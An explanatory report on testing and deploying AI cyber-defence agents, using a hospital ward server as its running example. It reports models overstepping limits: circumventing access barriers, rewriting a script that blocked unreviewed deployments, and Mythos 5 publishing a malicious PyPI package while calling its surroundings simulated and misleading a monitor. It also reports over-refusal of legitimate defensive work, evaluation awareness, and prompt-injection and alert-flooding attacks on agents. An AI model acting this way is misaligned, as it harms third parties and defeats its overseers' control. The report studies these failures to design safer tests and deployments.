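GPT-6 Astra, the next model, did much better on OpenAI's office tasks. The table shows the results for three kinds of harm, with and without the written policy on when to seek approval.

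| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions but did not reduce service disruption, possibly because a model requests permission before a step it identifies as drastic, like deleting a file, but not before a routine change that happens to take a service down. The rates are too low to be sure of this. Every task could also be completed safely, which may not be true for a defender facing a real attack.

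OpenAI also tested how the models respond to a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This matters to a hospital that relies on its containment system to refuse unapproved isolations, because an agent that can't isolate the ward server might disable the server's network port instead.

The largest comparison used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models continue from there, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch. Astra rewrote the script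 that prevented such deployments and went ahead.

The monitor may have missed more of Astra's destructive actions, which would account for some of the improvement. It judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The actions themselves would still have been visible, so I don't expect this to explain the whole difference.

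### Discounting the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

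Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but its earlier commitments led it to explain them away.

The effect of reminders also faded quickly. When Anthropic replayed the incident and inserted a statement of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the statement came right before its next turn, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a target that it had identified as a real company. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a banner prohibiting access cut the rate of engagement from about 69% to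 23%.

These models were instructed to attack, so the rates are weak evidence about defenders, but the same mechanism may affect them. An agent that has spent thirty steps arguing that the ward server is compromised may mistake a nurse's login for the intruder's. This suggests two precautions. When the agent tries to isolate the server, the containment system can show it what the server does, instead of relying on instructions from hours before. A fresh copy of the model can also judge the raw evidence without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Withholding that reasoning matters because Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident after the model's arguments persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

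In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### Models that won't defend

An agent can also fail by declining to help. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in a US collegiate competition. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate varied with the task:

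| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they had authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. Removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the statement itself explains at least part of the difference. Students may also have mentioned authorisation only when asking for something that sounded dangerous. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. This is awkward for a defensive agent, because its standing instructions will normally say that it is authorised to do security work.

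The study counts vague, generic advice as a refusal, and it covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. But the problem persisted in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that responders tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

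In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief, Delangue, said, "You can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His company distributes open models and benefits from this argument, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and first-hand. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the intruders were agents running a hacking evaluation. The incident therefore illustrates both failures, since some models attacked a company they should have left alone and others then declined to help it recover.

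OpenAI warns in the same post that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work. If its monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task is running through the API, as an autonomous defender probably would be, the task stops. An operator who depends on such a model needs a second one ready, or at least a playbook that takes over when the model stops.

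### Designing a sound test

A good test would present the same alert on machines of different criticality, such as an office laptop and a ward server. If the alert is right 9% of the time, the agent should isolate the laptop and leave the server connected. The designer can count the pair as passed only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that isolates everything or nothing fails every pair.

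The 9% chance of an attack has to hold across the test as a whole. The designer can generate 100 incidents that begin with the same evidence, make nine of them attacks, and score the agent on its total across all 100. Judging each decision by its outcome would penalise sensible choices that happened to turn out badly.

The totals should then weight each error by its harm. Suppose a test has 100 such alerts on laptops and 100 on ward servers, with nine real attacks in each group, and assigns each error the harm given in the running example.

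| What the agent does | False containments | Missed attacks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates everything | 182 | 0 | 6,100 |
| Isolates nothing | 0 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Isolates only ward servers | 91 | 9 | 6,900 |
| Isolates only laptops | 91 | 9 | 1,000 |

The last two agents make the same number of errors, but one does almost seven times as much harm as the other. An agent that isolates nothing makes the fewest errors, 18 out of 200, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it first, even though it does 80% more harm than the agent that isolates only laptops.

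Someone has to supply the harm figures. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose checking each containment action for cascading failures on a simplified digital copy of the network before the agent acts on the real one. The copy could also help in testing agents, since it would show which services each action takes down, but it wouldn't show how much losing them would harm a hospital ward.

OpenSec lacks harmless activity that resembles an attack. A test should include approved file migrations, overnight backups, authorised security scans and administrators working late, and many episodes should contain no attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, is closer to that work because the agent starts from a single alert and searches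 a live log system before deciding whether to escalate. However, it tests only triage and does not cover containment.

The share of real alerts in a test matters as much as the test's content, because of the base-rate problem. Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and mistook four of the 50 false ones for real. At the same error rates, if one alert in 1,000 were real, only about 1.2% of the alerts it called real would actually be real. Designers can keep a balanced test, which costs less to run, as long as they reweight the results to match the share of real alerts on the network where the agent will work.

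Some cases should leave the machine out of the inventory, or list it wrongly, to test whether the agent finds out what the machine does before isolating it. The Sol incident suggests a variant in which the named target is missing and a similarly named machine is present. These tests only work if the agent has the means to be careful. OpenSec's defender can't restrict a host's connections, lift an isolation or consult a person, so it must choose between full containment and none.

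Anthropic's tests missed the behaviour behind its incidents because none of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. For a defence agent, the equivalent of such a task is an attack that it can't stop without exceeding its authority. The test should check that the agent responds correctly, by taking the steps it is allowed to take, calling someone and waiting.

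Experienced analysts should take the test too. Barnes labels how well calibrated a model is by comparing it with other models. Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether a 45% false containment rate is worse than an analyst's would be with the same logs and 15 steps.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a ward server in 1% of cases. It still has about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 independent test runs without doing so. At the 95% confidence level, 300 clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%. In general, zero failures in n runs rules out only rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

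A rate of 1% can be plenty. At 50 alerts a day on critical servers, it means a wrongful isolation every other day.

The runs also have to be independent of each other and resemble conditions on the real network. Three hundred versions of ten basic scenarios may provide little more information than ten runs if the agent handles all versions of a scenario the same way. Astra never attacked two services that OpenAI had planted as bait in a hacking exercise, but OpenAI says this provides limited evidence about other tasks.

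### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, the figure for Astra was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

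The bias could go either way. A model that expects a grade may be more careful than usual, but one that thinks the network is fake may be less careful, since isolating a simulated ward would harm nobody. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear whether they would have held back on a real network. Mythos 5 has also stated that its surroundings were simulated when they were not.

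Designers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real incidents. When OpenAI asked a model to identify the real conversation in pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Designers can also compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after tasks where either model mentioned a test were excluded, which is mildly reassuring. However, this doesn't account for a model that suspects a test without mentioning it.

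Varying the apparent stakes is a more informative check. If an agent isolates the ward server equally often whether the logs appear to come from a training network or a working hospital, any suspicion that the scenario isn't real probably isn't driving its choices. If the rates differ, the result from the more realistic version is the one to use.

### Shadow operation and staged authority

In shadow operation, the agent receives live alerts and records what it would do, while other software blocks its actions so that they can't harm a patient. The alerts include harmless activity that resembles an attack, in the proportions that occur in practice. Staff can compare the agent's proposals with what investigators later establish.

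A test in which the agent proposes actions and an analyst decides whether to take them is much better at finding false containments than missed attacks. A hospital that faces one serious intrusion a year would have almost no missed attacks to score, so it would have to stage attacks of its own. The agent also doesn't see the results of its choices. If it proposes isolating a laptop and the analyst leaves the laptop connected, everything the agent observes afterwards follows from the analyst's decision.

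The hospital can then extend the agent's authority in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose actions | Simulated tests of both kinds of error |
| 2 | Apply narrow restrictions that expire | A shadow period with staged attacks |
| 3 | Isolate office laptops for a limited time | Restrictions that rarely disrupted anyone |
| 4 | Isolate a ward server | Probably more than live operation can supply |

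The last row follows from how often each machine produces alerts. If the agent handles 20 laptop alerts a day, it will make 300 decisions in 15 days. If the ward server produces one alert a week, 300 decisions will take nearly six years, and even a perfect record would then only rule out failure rates above 1%. The hospital would have to rely on simulation for most of its evidence about the server, where a mistake does the most harm, which is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval there.

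OpenAI followed a similar sequence with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted internal use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. A hospital that buys its agent from a vendor should repeat the sequence whenever the underlying model changes, because an upgrade can be less restrained than the previous version. Sol overreached more than the model it replaced, and Sonnet 4.6 made false containments in twice as many OpenSec episodes as Sonnet 4.5.

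## How can attackers exploit an agent's caution or haste?

An attacker who knows how a defensive agent makes decisions can use that knowledge against its owner. If the agent acts quickly on weak evidence, the attacker can plant false evidence that leads it to shut down healthy machines. If it hesitates to act on critical machines, the attacker can hide on them, finish the attack before anyone approves a response, or overwhelm the reviewers with requests. Newer language models follow planted instructions much less often than the models in OpenSec did, but this doesn't help when the planted evidence contains no instructions. Narrow measures on critical machines are probably the best remedy, though most remedies haven't been tested on agents that can take containment actions.

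### Rules that attackers can learn

The D/L rule assumes that the rates of attacks and false alarms are fixed, but an attacker can change both. *Audit Games* (2013) models this with a hospital that checks who has opened patients' records and an employee who wants to snoop. The hospital commits to a checking policy, and the employee picks the best response to it. The paper assumes that the policy is public, on the principle that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. The assumption seems right for defensive agents too, since an attacker can often buy the same product and practise against it.

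Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* models intrusion as a game in which the attacker sees every alert and every past defensive action, while the defender sees only the alerts. The attacker's best response is to break in when the defender is unlikely to act and withdraw when the defender becomes likely to act.

Websites had a simple form of this problem with account lockout, which disables an account after several wrong passwords. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, gives the example of eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user name. In an auction's last minutes, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, lock the bidder out and win. The attack needs no programming skill. MITRE advises designers of security features to "consider how they can be misused and made to turn on themselves".

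MITRE's *CWE-645* suggests considering where login attempts come from, or making the user's computer solve a puzzle instead of locking the account. It also suggests making lockouts longer as failed logins increase, but a persistent attacker can still lock the owner out completely. Automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of this risk, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*.

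In one of *SecODD*'s imagined scenarios, a defensive agent locks out a whole organisation. Clocks drift after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. The scenario involves no attacker, but someone who could produce a similar burst might get the same result.

### Planted evidence

Suppose that nine in ten alerts of a certain kind on the ward server are real, so the agent isolates the server whenever it sees one. An attacker learns to imitate the signs that set off these alerts and triggers as many false alerts as there are real ones. For every nine real alerts there are now ten false ones, so only 47% of the alerts are real.

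Planted alerts can exploit an agent's haste at first and its caution later. If the agent still assumes the old rate of 90%, each planted alert makes it isolate the server, which does 60 units of damage to the ward without the attacker breaking in. If the agent learns the new rate, its estimate falls below the 60% threshold and it stops isolating the server during real attacks.

Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read and the model follows them. Defensive agents can't avoid such text, because they have to read attackers' emails and logs of attackers' activity. Barnes expects attackers to use prompt injection to cause false containments. OpenSec, his simulated-incident benchmark, includes planted text at three levels of sophistication. The table shows how often each model's actions used the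 planted text.

| Model | Obvious commands | Text that fits the incident | Complex text, such as several steps or languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Text that fitted the incident worked best on every model, succeeding in 15–25% of episodes. The differences between models with this text could easily be due to chance, since with 40 episodes the 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from about 10% to 35%.

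These rates don't measure induced false containment directly. Barnes counts a violation when an agent's action contains a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text, so a careful search of the logs for that domain counts, and so does mistakenly blocking it. Planted text that persuades a model to do nothing doesn't count, because it produces no action.

An attacker may not need to inject instructions. GPT-5.2 took containment action against something harmless in 82.5% of its episodes but had violations in at most about a third of them. A model that hasty might isolate a healthy server because something on it looks suspicious.

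### How newer models compare

There are no OpenSec results for the newest models, but other tests suggest a large improvement. In OpenAI's automated tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

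The number of attempts matters because an attacker can write to a network's logs as often as he likes. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some scenarios seem to resist repeated attacks. Even so, a hospital whose agent reads thousands of log entries a day may be at serious risk even if a single attempt rarely succeeds.

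Gray Swan's attacks on Astra used planted instructions to try to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments, not false containment. A forged record of a suspicious login may contain no instructions, so a model that ignores every planted command could still treat the record as genuine and isolate the server.

Planted text can also make a model overlook an attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on synthetic logs of attacks. They added text to fields that an outsider can write to, such as the user name in a failed login. Without defences, the text succeeded 26.6% of the time across all methods and tasks. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, but false claims of authority often did.

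Manipulation succeeded most often with summaries, at 38%, compared with 21% for classifying events or recommending a response. The manipulated summaries usually left out or played down the attack instead of calling it harmless, so a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary might see no reason to question it.

The model had no tools, so the experiment shows how text can distort a judgment but not what an agent would do as a result. The rates may also soon be out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that crude commands would work 92% of the time on an undefended classifier, but the real model's rate was zero.

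### A refuge on the ward server

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one host in 1,000 is compromised and 9% of alerts are correct. The agent acts on an office laptop when the probability of compromise reaches 1%, so an intruder there loses access at the first alert. The threshold for the ward server is 60%, so an intruder there can set off the same alert and keep access. At 5 units of damage a day, the intruder does the full 100 units in 20 days, even though the agent follows its rule at every alert.

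The attacker is safe only while he repeats one kind of activity that a harmless program might also repeat, such as copying files at night. A second, independent sign of an attack would lead the agent to remove him.

Intruders who know the rule will prefer ward servers, which makes alerts there more likely to be real. But ward servers would remain a refuge even if intruders targeted them much more often. If intruders compromised them ten times as often as before, an alert would be right 50% of the time, which is still too low for isolation. The rate would have to rise about 15-fold before a single alert reached the 60% needed. Even then, an agent that still assumed one host in 1,000 was compromised would not isolate the server.

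A narrower action removes most of the refuge. By the earlier calculation, an alert with a 9% chance of being correct justifies revoking the suspect credential. The agent will make about ten mistaken revocations for each correct one, and at 5 units each, all eleven do roughly 55 units of damage. That is less than the 80 units of loss they prevent, but the margin is not wide, and an attacker who plants extra false alerts could reverse the result.

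### Outrunning and flooding the reviewers

An intruder can also plan around the time an agent takes to get approval. If approval to isolate a server takes fifteen minutes, he can prepare elsewhere and do all his work on the server in ten. Delay also helps the attacker in OpenSec, who advances whether or not the defender acts. On average, GPT-5.2 first contained something at about step 4 of 15. Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious and gave the attacker much more time, first containing something at about step 11 in the episodes where it acted.

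An attacker can lengthen the wait for human review by triggering a flood of requests. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) points out that the channel between a detector and its human operator has a fixed capacity, so an attacker can overload it. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per request and an attacker triggers 120 requests an hour. After one hour, 90 requests are waiting, and a genuine request that arrives then will wait three hours for review.

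If the agent treats a reviewer's silence as approval, the attacker gets it to isolate healthy machines, while treating silence as refusal gives the attacker time. A reviewer who tries to keep up may approve nearly everything, as the Claude Code testers did after 50 requests.

Ranking the requests helps only if the attacker can't manipulate the ranking. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes an earlier method that fixes the order of priority before staff know how many alerts will arrive, and staff then investigate every higher-priority alert before any lower one. An attacker who can trigger enough top-priority alerts to keep staff busy can avoid investigation for activity that raises only lower-priority alerts.

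In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) model attacks that hide among feints, and train a program to make some alerts less noticeable so that an operator can finish inspecting the others. The program reduced risk by up to 20% in simulations, where the operators were modelled on psychological research. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposes that a detector send fewer alerts during a flood, dropping some if necessary, and keep a compressed record of the attack. Either approach may hide the alert about the real attack. Before an agent mutes requests about a critical machine, it should put a narrow, temporary restriction on that machine.

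### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Marking text that outsiders could have written | Pandey and Bhujang's test on one small model without tools |
| Two independent signs before containment | Proposed in *SecODD* |
| A limit on total containment per hour | Proposed, with no measured results |
| Narrow measures on critical machines | Commercial use in Microsoft's Defender |
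| Muting alerts during a flood | Huang and Zhu's simulations |
| Unpredictable responses | Use in airport security, and an emulated network for intrusion response |

An agent that weights evidence by source has to consider who could have written it. A server's record of a login time is fairly trustworthy if the server is healthy, but the attempted user name is whatever the visitor typed. When Pandey and Bhujang marked fields like the user name as untrusted data, the average success rate of planted text fell from 26.6% to 17.3%. Restricting the model to fixed answers as well reduced it to 11.8%. These averages include methods that almost never worked, so an attacker who chose the more effective ones would succeed more often. OpenSec labels its evidence by trustworthiness, but Barnes has not yet analysed whether models give the labels enough weight. An agent that distrusts outside text will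 also doubt some that is true, such as an urgent email from a nurse whose account it can't verify.

Two signs of an attack are independent only if one attacker can't easily forge both. Two logs from the same server may count as one sign, because an intruder who controls the server can edit both. Requiring a second sign also means missing more attacks. If two detectors each catch 70% of attacks independently, both will fire in only 49%. That may be acceptable before the agent isolates a ward server, but requiring two signs before it does anything at all would give attackers another way to avoid a response.

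A limit on containment would have reduced the harm from the mass lockout in *SecODD*, but an attacker can deliberately exhaust such a limit. If the agent may isolate five machines an hour, the attacker can plant evidence on five spare laptops and then attack a sixth machine. Limiting the total damage makes this harder, since a limit of 60 units of damage would let the agent isolate 60 laptops but only one ward server. When the agent reaches the limit, it should call a person and keep defending with narrow restrictions, because the attacker wants it to stop altogether.

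Those restrictions can be very precise. *Survivor* limits only the service that an intruder has taken over and leaves the rest of the machine running. For the mass lockout, *SecODD* suggests slowing logins, asking for extra proof of identity or blocking particular sources. Such measures reduce what an attacker gains from a planted alert, but they may not fully stop a real intruder.

Unpredictability is the countermeasure with the longest record outside computing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) cites programs at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals. These programs are built on models in which security forces commit to a randomised plan that attackers can study. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies the idea to alerts by randomising the order in which an auditor checks them. Hammar and Stadler's proof guarantees a stable pair of non-randomised strategies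 in their game only if the defender can always tell whether an intrusion is under way. Otherwise, one or both sides may have to randomise.

A hospital should randomise its checks but not its isolations, because a ward shouldn't lose its server by chance. Suppose the agent asks an analyst to investigate one in five of the 9% alerts on the ward server, chosen at random. An intruder who causes one alert a day then has about an 11% chance of going ten days without being investigated. At 9%, the analyst's answer is worth 3.6 units by the earlier calculation, but asking for it loses 5, so each check has a net loss of 1.4 units if the agent considers that alert alone. That loss is small compared with 20 days of undisturbed theft. The agent should log each random choice so that staff who review its decisions can tell a deliberate check from a fault.

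## How do simulators teach an agent the cost of disruption?

Simulators discourage disruption mostly through fixed penalties, such as subtracting one point each time the agent rebuilds a machine. Agents trained this way learn to leave a quiet network alone. But the penalty is usually the same for every machine, so they also learn to act on weaker evidence when a machine is more important, which is wrong for a server that a hospital ward relies on. Newer simulators also subtract points when simulated users can't do their work. This measures harm better, though designers still set most of the penalties by judgment.

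### The CAGE 2 network

Agents that learn by trial and error need to train where their mistakes do no harm. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, point out that an untrained agent would badly degrade service for ordinary users before it learned to behave reasonably. Many researchers therefore use CybORG, an open-source network simulator, and the CAGE challenges built on it.

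*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, in which the defender protects a network of 13 machines that supports a factory. The network has a subnet of user machines, a subnet of office servers and an operational subnet, whose main server keeps the factory working. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine, which the defender can't take back, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the network and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, takes over each subnet before moving to the next. A third does nothing, to test whether the defender recognises that there is no threat.

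The defender takes one action per turn. It can monitor the network, analyse one machine, set up a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time, remove a malicious program, or restore a machine to a clean state. Removal works only if the attacker hasn't gained administrator access. The defender cannot isolate a machine, so an agent trained in this simulator learns nothing directly about when to isolate a ward server.

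### What the penalties teach

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalties per turn: 0.1 for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server, 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 for restoring any machine. The restoration penalty represents the disruption that restoring a machine causes.

Restoring a user machine is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than ten turns. For a server, the threshold is about one turn. When the agent isn't sure that a machine is compromised, the D/L rule gives the minimum probability of compromise that justifies restoring it. D is always 1, and L is the penalty per turn multiplied by the number of turns the attacker would stay.

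| Machine | Penalty per turn while compromised | Restoring pays after | Threshold with 50 turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| User machine | 0.1 | 10 turns | 20% |
| Server | 1 | 1 turn | 2% |
| Operational server under disruption | 11 | Less than 1 turn | 0.2% |

These figures leave out the attacker's next move. An attacker can use a compromised user machine to reach the servers, so a well-trained agent should restore it sooner than the table implies.

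The thresholds are in the opposite order to those in the ward server example, where only the damage from containment differed between the laptop and the server. In CAGE 2, the loss rises with the machine's importance, but the damage from restoring it doesn't. The penalty for restoring a machine is the same whether or not anybody was using it, so it would be no higher for a server that patients depend on than for a spare one. With 50 turns left, the designers would have to set the penalty for restoring such a server at 30 points to raise its threshold to 60%.

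The penalty for restoring machines teaches a simple form of restraint. Almost all the agents that Kiely and colleagues evaluated scored zero, the best possible score, against the inactive attacker, which means that they never restored a machine when there was no attack. An agent that never restored anything would have scored the same, but these agents also limited real attacks. One of the best lost about 14 points in 100 turns against B-line and 17 against Meander, less than the penalty for two turns of disruption to the operational server. It mainly analysed machines and removed the attacker before he gained administrator access, while two other strong agents relied on decoys. Removal and decoys carry no penalty in CAGE 2, so the agents had good reason to prefer them to restoring.

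### Where the prices come from

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found no clear justification for the size of the rewards and penalties in the popular simulator Yawning Titan, and call them arbitrary. Yawning Titan deducts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, which is hard to defend if lifting isolation takes minutes and rebuilding a machine takes hours. It also gives the agent half a point for doing nothing.

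Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, show how easily such penalties can change. They worked in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where experts had set a 20-point penalty for a decoy. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make the defender more "proactive", one version turned that penalty into a 20-point bonus. It also added a 5-point penalty for doing nothing, so an agent trained on that reward loses points for restraint.

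Bates and colleagues also tested whether agents need the penalties. They trained some agents on a much simpler reward of one point for each turn on which the attacker had gained nothing beyond its foothold. To compare agents trained on different rewards, they counted compromised machines. In a faster version of CAGE 2, agents trained on the simpler reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines per turn, against 1.41 for agents trained on the standard penalties. The agents with the simpler reward also restored machines less often, although their reward did not penalise restoring.

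This is a useful warning against elaborate rewards, but a weak case for dropping the penalty for disruption. In the worst 5% of episodes, the agents with the simpler reward had 3.11 compromised machines per turn, compared with 2.02 for the others, and the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. Without a penalty, an agent avoids disruptive actions only when another action is more useful to it, and in Yawning Titan this restraint disappeared. When the attacker moved first each turn, the agents without a penalty restored a machine on all 100 turns, including the ten or so on which the attacker did nothing. Agents penalised half a point per restoration did so on 81 turns.

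### Counting the work that users lose

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, adds ordinary users. A team of five agents defends several connected networks. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the team loses points when the simulated users can't reach what they need. The users also create risk because they sometimes fall for phishing. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) adds that each episode has three phases with different priorities, so the same outage can matter more during a mission than before it.

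Penalising the agent for each failed user request suits a hospital better than a fixed penalty. If the agent takes a server offline while nobody needs it, no requests fail and the agent loses little. If forty people are using the server, the loss grows with each failed request. Actions also take time in CAGE 4. Restoring a machine takes five turns and removing a malicious program takes three, so either choice commits the agent for several turns.

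Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator's code still subtracts a flat one-point penalty for downtime for every Restore command, though the challenge's published reward tables omit it. The penalty applies even when the simulator discards the command because the agent is busy with an earlier action.

The omission matters because researchers compare agents by their scores. The two leading agents with published code are called KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

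| Per episode of 500 turns | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 187 | 136 |
| Of which the flat charge for restoring | 77 | 37 |
| Everything else | 110 | 99 |

The fixed penalty for each restoration accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between H-MARL Expert and KEEP. H-MARL Expert restores machines half as often as KEEP and still loses slightly fewer points on everything else, so the extra restorations appear to have brought no benefit on this network. KEEP's own precision measure supports this, with only 45.6% of its recoveries classed as correct. That figure depends on whether correctness is judged against the true state of the network or only the evidence the agent had.

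Some designs rule out restraint. According to Rice and colleagues, the language-model defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* had no Sleep action in its prompt, so that it would stay active. The paper later suggests that adding one could improve the defender's performance while earlier actions are still running.

### A separate penalty for false isolation

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes one of the few designs with a separate reward term for collateral disruption. In its version of Cyberwheel, a planner picks a subnet to defend and an executor picks the action. The defender loses 1 point for isolating a host and 0.1 for each turn afterwards, plus a further 10 if the host was clean. It gains 15 points for blocking the attacker's move to another machine.

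If isolating a compromised host blocks one such move, and p is the probability that the host is compromised, isolation pays when

15p − 10(1 − p) − 1 > 0

which means when p is above 44%, before counting the charge per turn. That is a far more cautious threshold than CAGE 2 teaches for a server. But the reward also offers 25 points for protecting a critical asset. If isolating a critical host earns that bonus too, its threshold falls to 22%, so the more important machine again needs less evidence.

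The penalty per turn is also capped at 1.5 points for all measures combined, so once 15 isolations or decoys are in place, keeping another host isolated adds nothing. The cap hardly matters on the smallest network, which has 15 hosts, but it matters more on the largest, which has 1,010.

The results don't show whether the penalty worked. With the language model Llama-3.3-70B as both planner and executor, the attacker moved to a new machine on only about 1% of turns at every network size. Agents trained by reinforcement learning allowed such moves on 18% of turns on the largest network. But the paper reports no rate of false isolation, so an agent that isolated far too many hosts could have produced the same figures. The language models also weren't trained on the reward, so the penalty can't have taught them anything.

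### Changing priorities without retraining

A hospital's priorities change during an attack, and retraining an agent takes too long to follow them. Mujtaba and colleagues, whose agent neglected three servers that its reward left out, tested a way to change an agent's behaviour while it runs, called test-time policy shaping. They kept the trained policy and mixed it with another that favours confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability (keeping services running):

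mixed policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × priority policy

The priority policy scores each action by how much it would help the chosen goal over the next turn, and gives higher probabilities to actions with scores closer to the best attainable. The agent follows its trained policy when α is 0 and the priority policy when α is 1. The adaptive switch described earlier moves α from 0 to 1 when an attacker hits a protected server.

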